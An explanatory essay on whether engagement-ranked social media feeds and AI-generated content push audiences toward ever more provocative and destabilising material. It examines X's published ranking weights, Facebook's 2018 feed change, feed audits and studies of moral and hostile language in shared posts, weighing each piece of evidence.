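# Engagement-optimised media, AI and the escalation of destabilising content

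## What the escalation claim says

The escalation claim is that media competing for attention grow steadily more provocative, norm-breaking and divisive, because each shock wears off and something stronger has to replace it. People made versions of the claim about newspapers in the nineteenth century. Since the 2010s they have mostly made it about social media, where software selects what each person sees, and lately about artificial intelligence, which can produce the material as well as rank it. If the claim is right, the effects would reach well beyond the people who watch the worst material to public culture, meaning the shared norms, references, ways of arguing and beliefs about one another that a society's media carry.

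### Recommenders, engagement and the price of attention

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper about ranking that might reduce division, gives the Twitter timeline, the Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage as examples. Most recommender systems pick, from a large pool, the items most likely to draw clicks, likes, comments, reshares and other reactions the platform can measure. These reactions are called engagement, and ordering posts by the engagement a model predicts for them is called engagement-based ranking.

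Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, define engagement as behaviour that occurs in normal use of a platform and that people take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation can be weak. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that someone may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation, and a system that counts replies and minutes will score both as successes. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection.

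Companies count these reactions because attention is scarce and advertisers will pay for it. The scarcity argument goes back to a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He also noticed that most of the burden falls on readers, who have to spend time on the information, and concluded that a good information system should reduce that time.

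A recommender is the kind of filter that Simon's argument calls for, but an advertising-funded platform earns more when the user spends more time. Tim Wu, a law professor, calls any business that attracts attention in order to resell it an attention merchant; the interview in Columbia Law School's *Paying (for) Attention* (2016) puts television channels, celebrities and Facebook in this category. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Wu's book *The Attention Merchants*, the trade began with New York's penny press in the nineteenth century, when owners realised that their readers' attention was the product and the advertisers were the customers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now does this on a very large scale. It took in nearly $65 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier (Hutchinson, *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*, 2026). MediaPost's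 *Meta Q3* (2026) records rises in both the number of ads shown and their price.

More engagement does not always bring in more money, though. Stray and colleagues note that better content selection often fails to increase revenue directly. They add that a subscription service needs people to stay for months, and current recommenders are poor at predicting whether they will. A company can therefore have commercial reasons to hold back some of the material that draws the most clicks today.

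### Constant bias and escalation

The escalation claim is that typical successful content keeps getting more extreme, so that what did well last year looks tame this year. In arguments about feeds, people often conflate this with a milder claim about a constant bias towards provocative material. The milder claim is that, at any given moment, an engagement-ranked feed contains more of this material than a chronological feed would (one that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first).

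Probably the best-known statement of the stronger claim is *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an opinion essay in The New York Times by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018). While Tufekci was watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article in 2016, YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-leaning conspiracy theories. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving more sugary and fatty food. "Over time, our tastes adjust", she wrote, and the diners ask for more.

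That claim describes escalation and proposes a mechanism for it. But in the same essay, Tufekci allowed that the algorithm might simply have detected that people are drawn "to incendiary content in general". That would be a constant bias, and it fits what she saw on her screen equally well. A viewer can go from jogging to ultramarathons in one evening while YouTube's running videos as a whole are no more extreme than they were the year before. Tufekci also asserted that viewers' tastes adjust, but her exercise looked at what YouTube recommended and could not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

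Suppose provocativeness is scored from 0 to 100, an audience regards 10 as normal, and the post that does best is always 5 points above normal. If the audience's idea of normal never moves, the winning post stays at 15. If normal instead moves each month by a fifth of the distance to the winning post, then after one month normal is 11 and the winning post is at 16. After a year they are at 22 and 27. The numbers are invented, but the ranking and the 5-point taste for provocation are the same in both cases, so all of the escalation comes from the change in what the audience regards as normal.

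An experiment that compares an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one during a single month could find more provocative posts in the ranked feed whether or not escalation is happening. To tell whether it is, researchers need measurements repeated over years, or direct evidence that people's sense of what is normal has shifted.

### Four conditions

For content to escalate, and to keep escalating, four things have to hold at once:

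1. Departures from the normal earn more engagement, and so more distribution, than normal material does.
2. The audience's sense of normal adapts to what it sees.
3. Creators or machines can supply the next step, and have a reason to.
4. Nothing stops the process, whether disgust, boredom, advertisers, platform rules or the law.

If departures from the normal aren't rewarded, few people will see a shocking post. If the audience doesn't adapt, the result is the constant bias described above. If nobody can make more extreme content, or something stops them, content may escalate for a while and then level off. That could still be unpleasant, but it is a different prediction from endless escalation.

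The escalation claim does not require anyone to intend the outcome. Tufekci said that no cabal of engineers was plotting it. Stray and colleagues describe most working recommenders as "myopic", meaning that they rank items by a user's predicted immediate response, without accounting for longer-term effects on that user. Any escalation would be a by-product of many short-sighted choices, made by software and by the people who post.

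Viewers can adapt in more than one way. One is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus after repeated exposure, as when a viewer stops flinching at insults. Another is a change in the perceived norm, which is what people believe others think or find acceptable. A viewer may still flinch at insults but conclude from the feed, perhaps wrongly, that everybody else now finds them acceptable. Either change could allow content to escalate further.

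*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) found that people whose ideologies changed in a more extreme way had more consistently watched videos high in anger and grievance. Its likely explanation is a loop in which creators learn that emotional intensity is rewarded and supply more of it. The loop is plausible, but the association in viewing does not establish it, because people who are already becoming angrier may seek out angry videos.

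Wu thought the competition for attention was usually a race to the bottom, but in 2016 he saw signs of a revolt that might stop it. People were blocking ads, worrying about screen time and paying for Netflix to avoid commercial breaks.

Drift toward extremes can also happen without any change in taste. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Le Mens and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of popularity-based ranking, tested with simulations and with experiments on hundreds of people. When trained on real data, the model showed three patterns: people click what is near the top, they prefer content from their own side, and more extreme users are more active. When rankings were personalised and rewarded active engagement, users in the model moved toward increasingly extreme and polarised news across a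 wide range of settings. None of the three patterns requires a shift in what people consider normal. But a loop that only reorders existing articles can go no further than the most extreme article in the pool. Further escalation would need new and stronger material, so it also depends on supply.

A claim with four parts is also easier to believe than it should be. Someone who is 70% confident in each condition, and treats them as independent, should be only about 24% confident in all four together. The conditions are probably not independent, which makes the full claim somewhat more likely. An audience that has grown used to cruelty is also less likely to complain about it, so adaptation weakens one of the brakes. Still, much of the public argument is about the first condition, and good evidence for that condition supports the full claim much less than it seems to.

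### Norm-violating and destabilising content

So far "extreme" and "provocative" have covered several different things. An ultramarathon is extreme, and it threatens nobody.

Norm-violating content is material that breaks what its audience regards as acceptable, whether or not it breaks a rule or a law. Destabilising content is material that tends to weaken shared norms, trust or peaceful relations between groups. The two often overlap, but either can occur without the other. When Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960, they broke a norm that many white Americans took seriously, and the country is better for it. A gross-out prank video also breaks norms but has little effect on trust. A soft-spoken video with charts and no rude words, which falsely tells viewers that officials in their county threw away ballots, offends nobody's sense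 of decency. But if enough people believe it, the loser of the next election will find it harder to concede.

Whether a post breaks a norm also depends on its audience. Stray and colleagues cite the Myanmar military's use of social media to spread hate speech and disinformation against the Rohingya minority, in a campaign linked to grave human rights abuses. Such posts may not have broken any norm for readers who already despised the Rohingya, but that makes the posts no less destabilising, and arguably more so.

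The same survey separates polarisation, a mass hardening of political divisions, from radicalisation, in which a small number of people violate mainstream norms and may turn to violence. A country could polarise badly while everyone stayed polite. So a study that counts swear words or insults measures incivility, but a rising or flat count doesn't by itself show whether society is becoming less stable.

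### Where the idea came from

The complaint is much older than social media feeds. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis accused the press of overstepping the bounds of decency in every direction. They wrote that gossip had become a trade in which "the supply creates the demand". Each crop of it "becomes the seed of more" and lowers social standards in proportion to its circulation. This is nearly the whole escalation claim, including adaptation, and the legal right they proposed was meant to curb the process. The newspapers of the following century offer a historical test of their claim.

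The modern version took shape among critics of platform design in the 2010s. In *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization*, Ingram (2018) reported that Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender, found its recommendations overwhelmingly contentious and inflammatory. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's own exercise unscientific but added that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. These sources are not fully independent, since Chaslot helped the Journal and Tufekci cited both. The US Senate took up the argument in June 2019 at a hearing titled *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, testified there that companies were racing to capture attention by exploiting ever more basic human weaknesses.

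A memorable version of the idea comes from fiction. In Scott Alexander's short story "Sort by Controversial", published on the blog Slate Star Codex in October 2018, a company trains a neural network on Reddit, a discussion site where users can sort posts by how controversial they are. "Controversy sells, so we trained our network to predict this too," the narrator says. The network then learns to write its own statements, and the staff test one on themselves, about the design of their software. In the passage that Boing Boing reprints, the narrator finds the proposal obviously terrible, while a colleague named Shiri finds it so obviously right that she thinks the company is more or less doing it already. They ask two senior programmers to settle the matter, but the programmers disagree too. The story calls such a statement a Scissor, and the term is now used outside the story. LessWrong,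 a discussion forum, defines a "scissors statement" as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement.

The story only loosely illustrates escalation. Its network finds the most divisive sentence more or less straight away, so nobody's sense of normal has to shift slowly. The quarrel does escalate. In the lines that Friar Musings' *The Scissors Algorithm* quotes, each side starts by thinking the other an imbecile and ends by trying to make everybody hate them. The story is mainly about an extreme case of supply, in which a machine can always write the next thing to fight over.

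In a MetaFilter discussion of the story (2019), one commenter argued that the real controversies in it are flashpoints for divisions that already existed. Another thought a true Scissor would have to cut across existing ideologies, like the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, and couldn't imagine a political statement that did so. These are anonymous comments on fiction, but the objection also applies to real feeds. If the division came first, divisive content may be mostly a symptom of it, and removing that content from a feed would leave the division in place.

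Machine-learned models now select and order the posts in the large platforms' main feeds, which also carry AI-generated pictures, video and audio. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that realistic AI-generated media without an "AI content" label may become ineligible for recommendation on Facebook and Instagram, as EconoTimes reported in *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

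## How feeds are ranked and what the ranking selects

The first condition for escalation is that content that departs from the normal gets extra distribution. Whether it does depends on a calculation that a platform's software runs when somebody opens the app. X (formerly Twitter) released much of the code for its calculation in March 2023 and again in January 2026, and in August 2026 it published the numbers that the code uses. Facebook has been less open. The Washington Post had to use leaked documents and interviews with employees to learn how the company weighted emojis, videos and subject matter, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

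### From candidate posts to a score

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guided tour of X's 2026 code, sets out the order of events. The software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers and look promising given what the user has engaged with before. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. It estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, report it and so on. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight that X has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

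score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

The system then cuts the score of any post from a stranger by a quarter. Second and later posts by the same author lose progressively more, and another step reduces the number of similar posts. Fifty posts reach the final checks, and 35 appear on the screen. Separate filters deal with spam and abuse, but the sum does not measure whether a post is true or kind, or whether the user will be glad to have read it.

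Social Media Today listed the main weights that X published in August 2026, in rounded form:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply had counted for much more in the 2023 code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights from that release as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

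The August weights multiply the predicted probability of each reaction, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Many users missed this when the weights came out. They divided the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a one in 10,000 chance that a user will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like would add. Reports are so rare that a small weight would barely affect the ranking. The same is true of copied links and, to a lesser degree, replies, so a high weight doesn't necessarily mean that X values a reaction highly.

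### How an irritating post wins

Suppose a user follows two accounts. One has posted a photograph of some home-grown tomatoes. The other has posted the opinion that people who rent their homes shouldn't vote in local elections. The model expects a 10% chance that the user will like the tomatoes, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a repost. For the post about renters it expects a 1% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply, because the user will want to tell the author off, and again a 1% chance of a repost. These probabilities are invented, but the weights are X's from August 2026:

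- Tomatoes: (0.5 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.005) + (1 × 0.01) = 0.085
- Renters: (0.5 × 0.01) + (5 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.01) = 0.215

The user is ten times as likely to like the post about tomatoes, but the post about renters scores two and a half times as high. With the 2023 reply weight of 13.5, it would have scored more than four times as high.

The negative weights can reverse the result. If the model also predicts a 0.4% chance that the user will tap "not interested" on the post about renters, that post loses about 0.17 points and the one about tomatoes ranks higher. Among irritating posts, the formula therefore favours those that annoy people enough to reply but not enough to hide them. Material that only repels people should do badly, which rules out the crudest version of the escalation claim.

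X also keeps changing the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* found that in the code X released in early December 2026, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" to 55.72. The like weight has grown proportionally more since August, so a predicted "not interested" now cancels about 79 predicted likes, down from 86. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated its file once since releasing the code. An audit of a feed therefore describes that month's formula, which may change by the next month.

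### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known change of weights is Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of early 2018, which gave comments, shares and reactions more influence over what people saw. According to *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025), the update also made the feed more personal by multiplying the weight of content and reactions from people who weren't the user's friends by 0.3 to 0.5.

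Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of what such a change does. The people in the model want to know some fact, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each of them has a private hunch, and a platform offers them a ranked list of news items, each with its own estimate. Before clicking, a person can see only which side an item is on. After clicking, the person may "highlight" the item, which means liking or sharing it. The platform orders the list by popularity:

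popularity = clicks + η × highlights

The parameter η (eta) is the number of clicks that one like or share is worth. An item that somebody clicks and then shares gains the equivalent of 1 + η clicks, so at η = 0 the platform counts only clicks.

People in the model click more on items from their own side and on items near the top of the list. They like or share an item only if it is close to what they already believed, and people with extreme beliefs do so more readily than moderates. Those assumptions are enough to produce the main result. Suppose a moderate article gets 60 clicks and 30% of its readers like or share it, while an extreme article gets 50 clicks and 50% of its readers do. If only clicks count, the moderate article ranks higher. If each like or share counts as much as two clicks (η = 2), the moderate article scores 60 + (2 × 18) = 96 and the extreme one scores 50 + (2 × 25)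 = 100. The extreme article then moves up the list, where more people click on it, and some of them share it too.

Engagement rises along with η because the list fills up with items that people like to share. Extremity rises because the people most inclined to share hold extreme views. Misinformation rises too, but this result is less robust than the one about extremity because it depends heavily on how the model defines misinformation. The model measures an item's misinformation as its distance from the true answer, and the items' estimates scatter evenly around the truth, so extreme items are further off on average. Germano and colleagues call the effect "crowding-out the truth". In a dispute where an outlying view is right, the same ranking could make the feed more accurate. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis was almost alone in insisting that doctors wash their hands before delivering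 babies, and a feed that amplified a few fierce supporters would have done some good.

The best η for the platform is generally higher than the best η for society, and Germano and colleagues suggest taxing likes and shares to narrow the difference. In an extension of the model, personalised rankings raise polarisation and engagement further but have little effect on misinformation.

To see whether anything like this happened in 2018, they used surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared changes over time among people who relied on the internet, and on Facebook in particular, for political information with changes over the same period among people who didn't. After the update, the first group became significantly more likely to report extreme ideological positions. Their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the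 other, also grew relative to the second group.

The subtraction removes influences that affected both groups equally, but not those that affected Facebook users more for reasons unrelated to Facebook's change, and 2018 offers plausible candidates. Italy held a general election that March in which two parties with large online followings, the Five Star Movement and the League, did very well, and the United States had midterm elections in November. People who get their political news online have also chosen to do so, and their views may already have been diverging from everyone else's. The rise in extremism does not seem to have been immediate. Germano and colleagues reasonably suggest that attitudes take time to change, but a delay also leaves more time for other causes to act. The estimate could instead be too low if Facebook's change also altered what newspapers and television covered,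 because it would then have affected the comparison group too. And since Facebook changed the weights and the degree of personalisation together, the surveys can't show which of them mattered.

### The same loop with real readers

Germano and Gómez also worked with D'Ignazi and colleagues on an experiment that put people into a version of the model. First, 432 Americans each looked at lists of ten articles about a single event, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. Roughly half of the participants with extreme views said they would like or share what they read, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists.

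Another 1,534 people used lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, whose order changed in response to earlier participants' choices. In one version, only clicks counted and everybody saw the same list. In the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had separate lists and η was 100, so an article gained 101 points when somebody liked or shared it and 1 point when somebody only read it. In the second version, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20%, and clicks on centrist articles fell by 15 to 20%. The average position of centrist articles dropped from 2.4, near the top, in the clicks-only version to 5.5 on the right-wing readers' list. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly, and neither did the overall extremism of what people clicked on in the climate change lists.

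This is good causal evidence that a ranking rule can change what people read, but weaker evidence about the effect of rewarding engagement. The two versions differed in personalisation as well as in the reward for likes and shares, and personalisation had the larger effect in the accompanying simulations. Counting a like as a hundred clicks is also a very strong setting. And participants had to click on something, whereas a bored or disgusted reader at home can stop reading.

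### What Twitter's ranking selected in 2023

Audits of real feeds compare what the algorithm showed people with what they would have seen without it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

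Angry tweets might do well simply because people follow angry accounts, which is why the comparison with a chronological feed matters. In the debate over YouTube, later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, so recommendations were only partly to blame. Milli and colleagues could hold each person's choice of accounts fixed in the chronological feed, but the ranked feed also drew on accounts that people didn't follow. The difference between the two feeds therefore reflects the larger pool of accounts as well as the order of the tweets.

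Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38%. Milli and colleagues report most results in standard deviations, which compare the size of a difference with the ordinary variation in the chronological feed. By that measure, expressed anger was 0.47 higher in the algorithm's picks across all tweets and 0.75 higher among political ones. Partisanship and hostility to the other side were each 0.24 higher. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same tweets with qualitatively similar results, so participants' sensitivity probably doesn't explain the differences.

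People reported more of every emotion in the survey after reading the ranked tweets, including happiness and anger. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger, on the theory that a platform wants its users to come back. People also felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17), but they gave that answer straight after each tweet. Studies disagree about whether feeds change anyone's politics for longer. Experiments on Meta's platforms found no political effects, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a shift toward conservative positions.

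Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Twitter was optimising for something much closer to time spent than to what users said they wanted.

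Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets according to what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same, which suggests that people objected to hostility toward their own side rather than to hostility in general. The pool of tweets was tiny, and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be willing to read.

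About 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed came from the reader's political opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed. This looks more like a ranking that favours tweets from people the user argues with than a filter bubble, and a later audit of X examined that possibility.

### Replies and the values people hold

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. This let the researchers identify which values made a post from those accounts more likely to appear in the person's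 ranked feed, and compare them with the values the person said they held.

A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between people's own values and the posts of the accounts they followed was 0.30. People mostly follow accounts that share their outlook. The average correlation between people's values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.15. This is too weak to mean that the feed showed people the opposite of what they believe, but an algorithm that had learned their values should have produced a clearly positive number.

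Posts that expressed conformity to rules, the security of society and respect for tradition were amplified the most, while posts about caring and concern for everyone lost out. This is surprising if one expects feeds to reward norm-breaking. The amplified posts were not necessarily placid, since a post demanding harsh punishment for rule-breakers can start a long argument, but the labels do show that in practice a post can be provocative without violating norms.

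Epstein and colleagues think that replies explain the mismatch. People tended to like and repost content that matched their values. The correlation for likes was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, and it was higher for reposts. For replies it was −0.07 and 0.06, respectively. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions recorded, but the 2023 code had weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A person who mostly likes pleasant posts but occasionally replies to criticise an opponent could therefore get a feed shaped by those replies.

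The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20). The accounts people followed can't explain the difference, because they matched both groups' values equally well. Epstein and colleagues favour an explanation based on the platform as a whole, where the posts that draw the most engagement mainly express values that Republicans hold. On this account, Democrats see more posts they object to, and some of them reply. The model learns that they reply to such posts and shows them more. Republicans more often reply to posts they partly agree with, so the same weight on replies pushes their feeds less far from their values.

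The evidence for the reply step in this account is limited. Replies made up 6.8% of the 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, which is about 65 replies split between two parties. A simpler explanation may be that X's ranking promotes posts expressing traditional values to everyone, for whatever reason. Democrats tend to rank caring and universal concern higher, and tradition lower, than Republicans do, so they would show the larger mismatch even if they never replied to anything. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein allowed that X might just have more right-wing content or that partisans might react differently.

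X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, was less cautious when responding to the study in August 2026, writing that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". Rage bait is content made to anger people so that they react to it. Bier said X had known that angry replies were bringing people more rage bait, and that the previous month the company had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. In JOPR's reading of the code, the change is smaller. When two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it to 20. In the earlier example, this would raise the tomato post's score from 0.085 to 0.16 if it came from a mutual follow. The post about renters would still rank higher at 0.215, unless it came from a stranger, in which case the discount would bring it down to a tie. A tenfold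 fall in rage bait would be a surprisingly large effect for this change alone. Still, Bier had no obvious reason to exaggerate the reply weight's role in the problem, and the statement is stronger evidence for the mechanism than 65 replies.

X's December 2026 code goes further by labelling posts that appear to fish for replies. X says predicted replies then don't count toward the post's rank. Mick thought the change was probably live but could not confirm it because one switch is missing from the public code.

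### Replies as a sign of quality

Li and Gao's study of misinformation on X treats replies in nearly the opposite way. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions that take one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones that require reading and writing. They fault X's formula for adding all the expected reactions together, because enough likes and reposts can then make up for a complete lack of thoughtful responses. They call this property engagement fungibility.

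The data came from about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. The researchers counted a post as low-credibility if it linked to a site on a list of unreliable sources, so the label rates the site rather than the particular claim. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46% on high-credibility ones. The researchers rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and simulated how posts would spread under other rules. Halving the reply weight didn't narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, but holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did, with no loss of engagement in the simulation.

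The paper's title slightly overstates this finding. The advantage Li and Gao found for low-credibility posts is relative to a different scoring rule, but on X itself the average low-credibility post received about a third as many views as the average high-credibility one.

The larger difficulty is that a reply takes effort whether it is thoughtful or hostile. If Bier and Epstein are right, many replies are quarrels, and a rule that requires replies before amplifying a post would still amplify the post about renters. Li and Gao could easily be right too that giving replies less weight helps dubious links that people repost without reading. X counts replies more between friends and less on posts that solicit them, which looks like an attempt to separate thoughtful replies from hostile ones, something a single weight for all replies can't do.

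### A bias at one moment

The audits are fairly strong evidence that Twitter's ranking favoured anger and hostility in 2023, and weaker evidence that X's ranking in 2024 departed from people's stated values, partly because of replies. Neither audit measured whether these effects grew over time. Epstein and colleagues write of "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment", but they collected feeds during a single period. Li and Gao held their simulated users and ranker fixed, so no feedback loop could develop. The experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues did include a loop, and in their simulations of it, extremism and polarisation rose, then levelled off after 200 to 300 interactions.

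Running the same audit every year would not fully solve the problem, because the chronological feed used as the baseline can also change. Milli and colleagues point out that if people learn to post what the algorithm rewards, more of that content will appear in the chronological feed too. If the share of political tweets that were angry rose from 62% to 72% in the engagement-ranked feed and from 52% to 62% in the chronological feed, public argument would have become much angrier, but the gap measured by an audit would still be ten points.

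## Why provocative material draws reactions and whether audiences get used to it

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published a note about how the company dealt with harmful posts. Facebook (2020) later emailed the full text to a Dutch working group on misinformation. The note discusses borderline content, which a platform's rules allow but which comes close to breaking them. Zuckerberg wrote that, according to the company's research, people engage more with a post on average as it nears the limit of the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This seemed to happen wherever the company drew the limit, and in almost every category. Photos just short of nudity got more engagement than other photos, and offensive posts that fell just outside the definition of hate speech also got more engagement.

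Suppose the rules ban everything above 80 on the earlier 0 to 100 scale of provocativeness. By Zuckerberg's account, posts at 79 do best. If the company moves the limit to 60 or 90, the posts that do best are at 59 or 89. A stricter limit makes the most successful posts milder, but people still gain by posting as close to the limit as they dare. Zuckerberg therefore thought that moving the limit would not remove the incentive, and he proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people.

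At least two kinds of taste could produce this pattern. People may react more strongly the more provocative a post is, in which case the peak sits at the limit only because the company deletes everything beyond it. Or they may react to how far a post goes beyond what they are used to, in which case a post at 59 feels more daring once the company bans anything above 60. Following posts at 59 while the limit moves from 80 to 60 could show which explanation is right. Their engagement per viewer would stay the same if people respond to provocation itself, and rise if people respond to the contrast with what they usually see.

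Provocation would escalate gradually only if audiences responded to how provocative a post is relative to what they are used to. If their taste for provocation were fixed, posts would go straight to the limit of what is allowed and stay there. Zuckerberg gave no figures that would help decide between the two, and did not explain whether "more engagement" meant more reactions per viewer or more reactions in total. If he meant the total, some of the pattern would come from Facebook's own ranking, which was already showing engaging posts to more people.

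### What people pass on

Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied sharing, because shares are public and easy to count. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used dictionaries of moral and emotional words, and focused on words that appear in both, such as "hate". Each of these moral-emotional words was associated with 19% more retweets for tweets about guns, 17% more for marriage and 24% more for climate, after allowing for influences such as the author's number of followers. Purely moral words made little or no difference. Most of the tweets were never retweeted, so these sizeable percentage increases apply to a small number of retweets.

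The study is better evidence that people share moral emotion, which can be positive, than that they share hostility. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with nearly twice as many retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. In the tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets.

It may not be very good evidence of either. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original results from the same data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects including COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit. In the simplest version of the test, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six. Those two collections also had the information needed to repeat the original study's adjustments, after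 which the effect remained in tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election (27% more sharing per word) but nearly disappeared in tweets about COVID-19 (1%).

Burton and colleagues then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections, and in five of them the letter count predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. People don't share tweets because of these letters. Perhaps longer tweets are shared more and also contain more of every letter. A correlation can therefore recur across several large sets of tweets without explaining why people share them.

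*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), by some of the original researchers, repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages with a plan fixed in advance. It found an effect of 15% per word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an effect of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. The link now looks real and somewhat smaller than first reported. But pooling correlations only makes the average correlation more certain. It doesn't answer the objection about X, Y and Z, which was that a correlation can be quite certain and still have nothing to do with the supposed cause.

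The effect also varies a lot around the average. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional wording spread widely on Chinese social media when people blamed individuals for an issue. For issues of governance, the effect weakened and could even reverse.

The numbers for political hostility are much larger. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as its politicians' names and labels like "far-right". Each such word was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a post being shared, about 4.8 times the average effect of a negative word and 6.7 times that of a moral-emotional word. The increase ranged from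 29% to 57% for news outlets and from 58% to 180% for members of Congress. Tweets by members of Congress got fewer retweets when they mentioned their own side.

A post that mentions the other side does not necessarily attack it, though. One of the most popular Facebook posts from the liberal outlets simply announced Donald Trump's impeachment. It counts as a post about the other side because Trump is a Republican, but people would presumably have shared such big news anyway. Facebook's reaction buttons are better evidence of hostility. Each word about the other side multiplied "angry" reactions by 3.3 for liberal outlets and by 1.8 for conservative ones. It multiplied "haha" reactions by 2.9 for liberal outlets and by 2.5 for conservative ones, so conservative outlets saw a larger increase in mockery than in anger.

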